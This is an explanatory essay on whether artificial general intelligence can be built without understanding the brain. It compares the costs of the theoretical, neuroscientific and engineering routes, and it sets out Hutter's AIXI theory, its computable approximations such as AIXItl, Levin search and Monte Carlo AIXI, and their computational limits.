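# Can general intelligence be built without first understanding the brain? Comparing the costs of theory, neuroscience and engineering

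## What does the question mean, and what is the argument?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and achieve goals across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it, and a machine that had it at about the human level or above would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some of the world's richest companies are trying to build one. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how much they need to know about the brain to do so. They disagree partly about cost, because neuroscience is slow and expensive and some people think AGI could be built for far less using mathematics or engineering.

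In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its typed conversation, regardless of how it worked inside. He also thought it unimportant that brains and computers both run on electricity, since a purely mechanical computer could carry out the same calculations. He suggested building something like a child's mind and teaching it, rather than programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that a programmer could easily write something similar.

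Five years later John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in the proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included networks of artificial neurons, but they did not ask for a map of the brain first. They thought the main obstacle was writing the programs rather than the speed or memory of computers. Turing's hope and the Dartmouth conjecture were both guesses. The argument about cost depends heavily on the description of intelligence being short or easy to find, and neither guess came with evidence that it is.

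### What counts as general intelligence

People use the term AGI to mean different things. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Lecture slides from the University of Central Florida give both this definition and another, which the news site The Information reported from a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft: a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. A machine could meet the second definition with one narrow skill that sells very well, so it is a poor guide to generality. The anthology *Artificial General Intelligence* prefers "general" to "human-level" because people are excellent at some tasks and bad at others, which makes a human level hard to define. This objection is fair, so "about the human level" can only be a rough mark.

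General intelligence in this sense also differs from *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ scores. In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences among people but considers it irrelevant to AI, because it covers only the narrow range of human intelligence and has little connection to any account of how thinking works.

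Whether a definition of intelligence includes efficiency greatly affects the resources needed to meet it. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a description from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which intelligence is optimisation power (roughly, the capacity to steer the world towards preferred outcomes) divided by the resources used. An agent that needed a galaxy of computers to win at noughts and crosses would score close to zero. If intelligence means the ability alone, an agent that could learn anything with unlimited computation is generally intelligent, however impractical. One example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer can run exactly. Separating the ability from the resources it requires makes the dispute easier to follow, because people are arguing about the resources.

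### Three routes

The theory-first route derives AGI from a mathematical theory. Its best-known proponent is Marcus Hutter, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Lex Fridman introduces Hutter's AIXI model as a mathematical approach to AGI in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*. In 2006 Hutter launched a 50,000-euro prize for compressing human knowledge without losing any of it, based on the idea that compressing well is closely related to intelligence.

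Researchers who take the brain-first route work out how the brain produces intelligence and then build something that does it the same way. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* describes a white paper in favour of closer ties between neuroscience and AI, signed by scientists including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

The engineering-first route is to build systems, make them bigger and keep what works. OpenAI and the other companies that train the largest language models favour it, at least in practice. World Finance's *The race to build a mind* traces their confidence partly to a Google study that found neural networks improve steadily and predictably as their size, data and computation grow. The article lists only two paths to AGI, large language models and systems inspired by the brain. It omits theory, probably because so few people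 work on it.

Actual projects mix the routes, and a single researcher may move between them. The labels describe where the decisive idea comes from.

### What "understanding the brain" means

A person can understand a machine in more than one way. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account in *Vision* (1982), where he separated three levels, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls computational, algorithmic and implementational. Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces Marr's questions for each level. The computational questions are what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate. The algorithmic questions are how the system represents its input and output, and what procedure turns one into the other. The implementational question is how the representation and the procedure exist physically.

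The University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* uses addition as its simple example, and it shows the separation clearly. Computationally, a shop till has to produce the sum of the prices, because that is what the customer owes. Algorithmically, it may hold the numbers in decimal or binary notation and add them column by column, carrying as it goes. Physically, it may do this with gears or transistors. A person could know all about the gears without realising that the machine adds. They could also know that it adds without knowing how.

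For the brain, the computational level is its *function*, meaning what the brain computes for the animal and why. The algorithmic level includes the *learning algorithm*, the procedure by which experience changes what the brain does. The implementational level is the hardware, up to the *full wiring*, the neurons and connections that neuroscientists map in a connectome. Understanding one level does not automatically explain another. Marr held that anatomy and physiology alone cannot explain why neurons in the visual system behave as they do. Columbia University's *David Marr’s Concept of a Computational Theory* makes the same point about computers, which no one could understand from the transistors and their connections without concepts such as an operating system. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that each level makes its own contribution and has its own methods. The computational level,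 for example, relates the mechanism to its surroundings, which determine what it needs to compute.

So "AGI without understanding the brain" could mean three different claims, which differ greatly in how much neuroscience they do without. AIXI, a theory about ideal agents in general, belongs to the computational level and doesn't address the other two. Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as the brain would. It requires detailed knowledge of the brain's hardware, but in principle it could succeed without its builders knowing the brain's learning algorithm.

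Some people think that even a perfect model of the brain would fall short. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* calls it unprecedented in science to expect a computed model of a natural phenomenon to be indistinguishable from the original. It proposes building artificial brain tissue that uses the actual physics of cognition, including the electromagnetic fields through which neurons may influence one another. The opposing view relies on multiple realizability, the principle that the same mental state can occur in quite different materials. Galois, a software company, illustrates the principle on its blog by remarking that early car engineers probably didn't obsess over the physiology of horses. The disagreement is about whether thinking is more like burning, which a simulation doesn't reproduce, or more like adding, which it does. Most AI research assumes, without proof, that intelligence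 is a matter of processing information and is therefore like adding.

Galois also reports a more moderate position, that AGI will need theories of how whole neural circuits behave, at a scale between single cells and the entire brain. On this view, researchers need to understand the brain's learning algorithm but not its full wiring.

Needing this knowledge is also different from benefiting from it. According to the title of the Algorithmic Bridge article, AI is doomed without neuroscience, which makes neuroscience *necessary*. The white paper, as the article quotes it, concludes that progress in neuroscience should continue to drive progress in AI, which requires only that neuroscience be *helpful*. A single AGI built by people ignorant of the brain's learning algorithm would refute the claim that they had to know it, but not the claim that knowing it would have saved them ten years. Testing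 the second claim would require estimating how the work would have gone with that knowledge, which is much harder than showing that a working machine exists.

### What the routes cost

The comparison involves at least five kinds of resource: researchers' time, money, computation, energy and data. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A computer's speed is the number of these operations it performs each second, written FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 10^20 FLOP. Training compute is the total computation used to train an AI model. Because these quantities vary so widely, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, two estimates that are three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of 1,000.

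The resources are only partly interchangeable. Money buys researchers' time, as well as computation and electricity at market prices, but it does not reliably produce a theorem. More computation can sometimes make up for less data or a cruder method, and a clever idea can reduce the computation needed, but no one can calculate the size of these trade-offs in advance.

It also matters whether a cost comes before or after someone has a working design. A cook developing a new cake recipe may spoil forty cakes over a winter before one comes out right. Those cakes and that time are the *discovery cost*, what it takes to find a working design. After that, each cake takes some flour, a few eggs and an hour of the oven. These are the *running cost*, what it takes to operate the design. The discovery cost can't be worked out from the finished cake and the price of its ingredients.

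The brain's low power use is a running cost. Its discovery cost was the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced it. Training an AI model is harder to classify. The first training run belongs with discovery, because nobody has a working system until it ends. Afterwards, a company can copy the trained model for almost nothing, whereas every human child has to learn to speak from the beginning. Comparing the electricity bill of a training run with the power use of an adult brain therefore compares a discovery cost with a running cost, and also leaves out the child's years of learning.

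### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the case for a cheap theoretical route goes as follows.

1. A few researchers, at little expense, have produced a formal theory of general intelligence that contains nothing about brains.
2. Neuroscience has spent billions of dollars and still has no full account of how the brain produces intelligent behaviour.
3. The chip industry and the largest AI projects show what engineering costs, and it costs a great deal.
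4. The brain shows that a design for general intelligence exists which is cheap to run.
5. So a theoretical route to AGI might be cheap, far cheaper than the route through neuroscience.

No author seems to have made this comparison in full, so the numbered version is a reconstruction. The theory in premise 1 is Hutter's. The contrast between premises 1 and 2 came up repeatedly in online debates about the risks of AI. Some of Hutter's admirers argued there that the theory of intelligence is simple, that the hard part is fitting it into a finite computer, and that other scientists were wrong to leave the matter to decades of neuroscience.

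Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. How much premise 1 contributes to the argument depends on what AIXI covers and how much computation an agent of that kind would need. The budgets and results of brain research bear on premise 2, and the prices of fabs (the factories that make computer chips) and of training runs bear on premise 3. The brain's energy use and sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) bear on premise 4. The history of AI could undermine the division between premises 2 and 3, because if the engineers took their central ideas from neuroscience, part of the cost of neuroscience should be counted as a cost of engineering. Premise 3 gives the cost of AGI only if today's AI systems are already generally intelligent. Otherwise it gives the cost of something less, and the remaining cost is unknown.

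Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, unless "might" means only that nobody has ruled it out. Premise 1 is about the discovery cost of a *theory*, and premise 4 is about the running cost of a *design*. The argument also needs a premise that getting from the theory to a design with a low running cost would cost little, and none of the four premises supports that. A definition can be easy to write because it leaves out the hard part. For example, it is easy to write a short program that tests every possible molecule as a cure for malaria, but writing it brings us no closer to a cure.

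Defenders of the theory reply that a formal definition turns a vague aim into a measurable one, such as predicting the next item in a sequence, and that engineers make faster progress when they can score their attempts. Hutter's compression prize works on this principle. The reply has some force, but a score helps people choose between designs only after somebody has thought of them.

The essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* comes closest to making the full comparison, and its arguments support the opposite conclusion. It accepts that AIXI proves there is a general theory of intelligence, but says AIXI is as far from real human-level intelligence as an abstract Turing machine with an infinite tape is from a supercomputer with the brain's capacity. It also notes that even a superhuman machine would depend on chip manufacturers, and through them on the whole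 world economy, for better hardware. Its most interesting objection is that intelligent researchers rely on luck for real novelty, just as evolution does, even though they can plan ahead, experiment directly and jump over gaps that evolution has to cross in small steps. If so, an efficient design may be hard to discover whoever is searching, and a good theory of the goal would not make it much easier.

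How much such discoveries depend on luck is an empirical question, and the essay offers examples rather than measurements. One of its challenges, to explain why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from only the rules, is also out of date, because DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and get each result immediately. A theorist looking for an efficient general design can't test each idea that quickly.

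## What does AIXI say about intelligence without mentioning the brain?

Hutter's theory combines a method of prediction with a method of choosing actions. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) credits the theory's ingredients to thinkers outside neuroscience: Ockham and Epicurus on how to treat competing explanations, Bayes on how to revise them, Turing, Kolmogorov and Solomonoff on programs and complexity, and Bellman on planning. Hutter expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but he thinks ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and can be described completely in mathematics. The theory is also compact enough to fit in 2 pages, the length of the shortest account of AIXI he had written by 2007; the others were 12, 60 and 300 pages long.

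### An agent and its environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins with an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far.

Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

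The framework uses a reward because a designer can't assume that the agent understands instructions. Animal trainers have the same problem and solve it with treats. An agent that only maximises reward can still learn chess or bookkeeping, depending on what the environment rewards. The framework doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so it applies to a computer, a dog or a person.

### Weighing explanations by their length

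To earn rewards in an unfamiliar environment, the agent has to predict it, but many explanations always fit the same observations. AIXI treats each explanation as a computer program and prefers short programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print a trillion coin tosses. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter compared this length to the size of the smallest possible self-extracting archive, a compressed file that unpacks itself without a separate program.

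The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the theory uses a fixed *reference machine*. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Programs written for it can run on another universal machine if a translator is put in front of them. The translator has a fixed length, so changing machines changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

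Solomonoff induction predicts by keeping every computable explanation that fits the data, following Epicurus, and giving more weight to shorter programs, following Ockham. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) explains these weights by imagining a machine whose program is written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 2-bit program then turns up with probability 1/4 and a particular 5-bit program with probability 1/32. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with that string.

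Suppose the data so far are 1, 1, 1 and only three programs fit, with weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs would be longer, and infinitely many would fit.) The weights add up to 13/32, and dividing each by that total gives shares that add up to 1.

| What the program prints | Length | Weight | Share after 1, 1, 1 | Share after 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 8/13 | 0 |
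| 1, 1, 1, 0, repeated | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| 1, 1, 1, then 0 for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

The 2-bit program predicts that the next symbol is 1 and the other two predict 0, so the probability of a 1 is 8/13, or about 62%. If a 0 arrives, the 2-bit program drops out. The remaining weights, 1/8 and 1/32, are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shares become 4/5 and 1/5. The 3-bit program now predicts a 1 and the 5-bit program a 0, so the probability of a 1 is 80%. As long as two programs have both predicted every symbol correctly, the ratio of their weights depends only on their lengths.

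Solomonoff proved that such a predictor makes few errors in total. In the simplest case, a 5-bit program generates the sequence without randomness. The predictor errs only when at least half of the surviving weight is on programs that don't predict the right symbol. Those programs then drop out, so each error at least halves the surviving weight. That weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 1/32, because the true program has weight 1/32 and never drops out. The predictor therefore makes at most five errors, however long the sequence continues. By the same reasoning, it makes at most $K(x)$ errors on any computable sequence $x$.

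For a source with some randomness, such as a biased coin, the bound applies to the probabilities:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here $\mu(1\mid x_{<t})$ is the true probability that symbol $t$ is a 1, given the symbols $x_{<t}$ before it. $M$ is the predictor's probability for the same event, $\mathbf{E}$ averages over the sequences the source might produce, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the source. The inequality holds up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. An infinite sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictor ends up with nearly the right probabilities.

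This is a strong guarantee, since it assumes only that some program describes the source. It limits the total error but not how late errors can occur, and it weakens as $K$ grows. For a source whose shortest description takes a million bits, the bound permits a million errors.

### Choosing actions

AIXI adds planning to this predictor. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line, in a form that he calls somewhat simplified:

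$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program, $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for its weight. $U$ is the reference machine. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that take the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input and print the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ and the rewards $r_1$ to $r_m$. Some of those observations and rewards have already arrived, and AIXI does all its learning by removing the programs that contradict them.

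The current cycle is $k$, and $m$ is the last cycle the agent considers. The square bracket adds up the rewards from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ covers everything the environment might send back in one cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for a later cycle, given what the agent will have seen by then. AIXI takes the action given by $\arg\max$ over $a_k$, which is the one with the highest expected total reward.

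A small example shows why the planning matters. Suppose the three programs from the table, with shares 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, describe a device with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 under all three. The right button gives nothing if the 2-bit program is true and 1 if either of the others is. With one press remaining, left is better, because right gives only 5/13 (about 0.38) on average. With two presses remaining, pressing left twice gives a total reward of 1. Pressing right first reveals whether right gives a reward, and then choosing the better button brings the average total to 14/13 (about 1.08). AIXI therefore presses right first, although its equation has no term for curiosity. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough.

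### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same materials to define intelligence for any agent. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula turns each part of the sentence into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

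The agent's policy is $\pi$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward it can expect in environment $\mu$, which represents its ability to achieve goals. The wide range of environments is $E$, the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, and the weighted sum, $\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

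Legg and Hutter think the formula captures generality because skill at one thing adds almost nothing to the sum. They compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The learner takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue does superbly in one fairly complex environment but fails in most others, including trivial ones. The crude learner does slightly better than chance almost everywhere, so it gets the higher score. An agent that remembers two steps back scores higher again, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. The measure therefore ranks simple agents in a sensible order, but Legg and Hutter are much less sure about people. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they allow that a person might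 not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

They also leave efficiency out deliberately. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Yudkowsky's definition, by contrast, divides by the resources used. Because their theory ignores those resources, it can't be evidence that general intelligence needs few of them to run.

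The weighting is easier to dispute than the rest. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, chess contributes at most $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score, which is negligible, and most of what people value is more complicated than chess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In defence of the weighting, Hutter told Lex Fridman that *if* the world is simple, one can prove that favouring simple explanations is in a certain sense the best possible policy. He believes that the world is simple because the known laws of physics are short. His reason is respectable, but this is a belief about physics that does not follow from the mathematics of intelligence.

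The formula also can't be used directly as a test, because no one can compute $K$. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the value but never finish, so a practical test has to approximate it.

### Where the theory breaks down

No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that prints some data, a machine would have to try every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. Computable versions of AIXI exist, but they need enormous amounts of computation.

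AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it can't model a world that contains itself or another agent like it. The theory therefore has little to offer on negotiation or trade between ideal agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a more damaging result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which is that the choice of reference machine can have a ruinous effect on how an agent acts. The translator argument shows that this choice hardly matters for prediction, and Legg and Hutter had expected its effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines.

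Their main construction, a "dogmatic" prior, starts from any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy and gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. They choose a reference machine that gives this punishing environment most of the weight, say 99%. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment looks exactly like the ordinary one, so no observation lowers its weight. Any deviation has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI obeys as long as the expected value of obeying is higher than that. If the policy predicts only every third symbol of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same and be less accurate than a coin flip.

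An AIXI built on one machine can therefore have almost the lowest possible intelligence when measured on another. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI's Pareto optimality, an older result, does not set it apart, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

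Leike and Hutter accept that these machines are unnatural choices, but they know of no definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 and failed. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one doesn't rule them out either, because the translators can be short in both directions. In the 99% case, 7 bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction grows with the length of the policy's description, but a policy such as "always press left" has a short description. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

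The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little. It correctly learns the value of the actions it takes but may never learn the value of those it avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can fix this, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one explanation at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that must sometimes take actions it already knows are very probably dangerous. They conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but that it is a theory of intelligence relative to a chosen machine. It's hard to dismiss this as an outsider's misunderstanding, since Hutter created AIXI.

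### Could a short program be enough?

The definition of AIXI fits on one line, which has led some to hope that a practical general intelligence could also be very short. Some enthusiasts have claimed that a few hundred lines of code would be enough. Legg (2006) found a mathematical limit to this hope in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

The proof starts with any computable predictor and builds a program that repeatedly runs it, checks which symbol it predicts next and prints the other one. The predictor is wrong about this sequence at every step. The program is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails completely on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can eventually learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more.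 Legg's result holds even if the predictor has unlimited data, memory and time.

He also shows that in any consistent formal system of mathematics there is a level of complexity, probably on the order of 1,000 bits, above which nobody can prove that a given predictor has this power, even when it does. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both results to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict the rewards. This is an awkward finding for the theory-first route, especially from a student of AIXI who later co-founded DeepMind.

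But the result only concerns predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity, and the sequences that short predictors fail to learn are extraordinarily hard to compute. Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence, however complex, whose $n$-th symbol some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps, at least from some point onwards. The weather, human speech and the stock market probably all belong in this easier class, since the physical world produces them. A short program that eventually learns everything people care about is therefore quite possible in principle.

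Legg's short predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, where $n$ is the number of symbols seen so far. It can be short only because it does an enormous amount of computation. Legg's results leave open whether a short program could learn the same things quickly, and the hope of cheap AGI depends on that. A fast learner may need a lot of built-in structure suited to the actual world, but the theorem doesn't show that it does, and AIXI doesn't specify what that structure would be.

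### Definition, specification or design?

The standard full treatment of the theory is the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt (2024), to which Genewein and colleagues refer readers for the open problems. Much recent work removes assumptions from the original theory. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a much wider range of goals and shows that a best policy still exists if the goal is mathematically continuous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the framework to agents that are part of their environment and must reason about others like themselves, which addresses the gap left by AIXI's incomputability.

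AIXI predicts the whole environment and then plans within that prediction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an alternative, AIQI, which directly predicts the total reward over the next $H$ steps that would follow from each action, rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels. Although AIQI is still an ideal agent, it brings the theory closer to practice, because some successful game-playing programs also learn the value of actions without a model of the game.

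Genewein and colleagues, who include the theory's founders, Hutter and Legg, still regard AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They suggest that it may help explain why training a very large model to predict text works so well, because good prediction on varied data is a limited form of Solomonoff induction. But they concede that researchers still lack practical algorithms that scale and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine.

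Thermodynamics is more useful to engineers than AIXI is. An engineer can calculate the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine from the two temperatures it runs between, and see that a hotter boiler would raise that limit. No one can calculate AIXI's score, so engineers can't measure how far a real system falls short of it.

This makes AIXI a definition of intelligence, complete only once someone has chosen a reference machine. It only partly works as a specification, because nobody can work out what AIXI would do in any realistic case, so nobody can check a machine's actions against it. People can use only its predictive half to score systems, as in Hutter's compression prize. AIXI is also not a design, because it has no procedure for finding good explanations without going through all the bad ones, which is what a machine with limited computing resources needs most. The first premise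 of the cheap-theory argument is therefore true only if "theory" means a definition.

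## How much computation would an AIXI-style agent need?

No computer can run AIXI, so estimates of the computation needed have to use versions that a computer could run in principle. The best-known is Hutter's AIXItl. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* outlined it, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gave the full construction. AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and allows each program at most $t$ steps per decision.

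### How AIXItl works

Suppose some program of at most $l$ bits behaves intelligently and needs at most $t$ steps to choose each action. Nobody knows which program it is, but an agent could run every program within those limits and copy the best one, though the hard part is recognising which one is best.

AIXItl requires each program to print an estimate of its total future reward along with its action. Without a check, a program that always printed the highest possible estimate would be chosen every time. AIXItl therefore only uses programs that provably never overstate their expected reward.

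1. Before the first decision, go through every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its expected reward.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each decision, run all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps. Any program that has not answered by then gets a rating of zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest number, observe the result and return to step 3.

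Hutter proves that, when programs are judged by the numbers they print, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl is also very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits. Like Legg's short predictor, it relies on an enormous amount of computation instead of a long program.

Each decision takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps, because there are about $2^l$ programs to run. The preparation takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, which is usually far more, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. AIXItl therefore needs exponential time both to prepare and to make each decision. Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large. He also points out that AIXItl may miss a program that acts well but can't produce a high enough number to justify its actions.

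Hutter's example of code-breaking shows how the theory came to leave out computation. Anyone can break RSA, a widely used encryption method, by finding the two prime factors of a very large public number. The instruction "find the factors, then decrypt" is short, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it, but a real computer would take impractically long to carry it out. Hutter regards this separation of learning from computing as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. It also means that AIXI's guarantees concern how much an agent must observe, not how much it must compute.

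### What fifty bytes would cost

Every extra bit doubles the number of programs. At $l=399$ bits, which is just under 50 bytes or one short line of text, there are about $1.3\times10^{120}$ programs. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations since the Big Bang, because the energy in a physical system limits how fast it can change state. Running every 399-bit program for a single step would therefore exceed Lloyd's limit.

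This slightly overstates the computation needed for each decision, because AIXItl runs only the programs that have a proof, and there may be far fewer of those. But it must search $2^{l_P}$ strings to find the proofs, so it is still impractical. A quantum computer could in principle search $2^l$ possibilities in about $2^{l/2}$ steps, which would raise the limit from 50 bytes to 100.

Actual computers reach their limit much sooner. A supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second could run one step of every 84-bit (less than 11-byte) program in a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year over the last decade. At that rate, the length of the programs that exhaustive search can cover would grow by two bits a year, or one character every four years.

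No one knows the length of the shortest generally intelligent program, but it is very unlikely to fit into 50 bytes. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that even a model of one person's surroundings would be too long for AIXItl to find. Susumu Katayama proposed stronger alternatives in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018). One uses a programming language in which every program eventually stops, but according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* it also takes far too long to run.

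### Levin search and its constant

AIXItl belongs to a family of methods that began with a search procedure the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the two prime factors of a large number, where anyone can check an answer by multiplying.

Levin search runs all programs side by side and checks their outputs. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time, the same weight that Solomonoff induction would give it. If some program of $\ell$ bits solves the problem in $T$ steps, Levin search will therefore solve it in at most about $2^{\ell}\cdot T$ steps, plus the time for checking, even if nobody knows beforehand which program works.

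The factor $2^{\ell}$ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so it is the same for a ten-digit number as for a million-digit one. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare methods, because they care most about how running time grows with problem size. By that standard, Levin search is as fast as the best possible method for every problem of this kind.

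The constant factor in Levin search is too large for practical use. If a 100-bit program could solve a problem in a microsecond, Levin search would be guaranteed to solve it only within about $2^{100}$ microseconds. That is 40 million billion years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe. The search might finish sooner if a shorter program also works, but there is no guarantee that one does.

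In 2002 Hutter described an algorithm that reduces the factor to five by searching for proofs that one program does the same job as another, but faster. The search adds to the running time once instead of multiplying it, but the time it adds grows exponentially with the length of the proof. This moves computation from one part of the calculation to another, as happens between AIXItl's preparation and its decisions.

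These methods do work on very small problems. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, mention several successful applications but consider the methods impractical in general. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 search for neural networks with short descriptions, but finds that neither this nor the work of Levin, Solomonoff and Hutter led directly to a practical way of training large networks.

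### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness, Hutter and colleagues replaced both halves of AIXI with methods a desktop computer could run, and no longer tried to consider all programs. They described the result as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

The agent learns by *context tree weighting*, a method from data compression. Its models are trees that predict the next bit from the last few bits. A small tree might contain the rule "if the last bit was 1, the next is probably 0; otherwise it could be either". The method averages the predictions of all such trees up to a chosen depth, giving small trees more weight. With a depth of 5 there are 458,330 trees, but they overlap so much that a computer can average them exactly in a number of steps proportional to the depth. This keeps AIXI's preference for simple explanations but leaves out any explanation that requires counting, arithmetic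 or a long memory.

The agent plans using Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a sample of possible futures rather than all of them. It repeatedly simulates a sequence of its own actions and the responses its model predicts. It spends more simulations on actions that have turned out well so far, but still tries the others occasionally. In the version of Pac-Man used to test it, there are up to $2^{104}$ combinations of actions and responses over four moves. The agent ran 500 simulations per move while it was learning.

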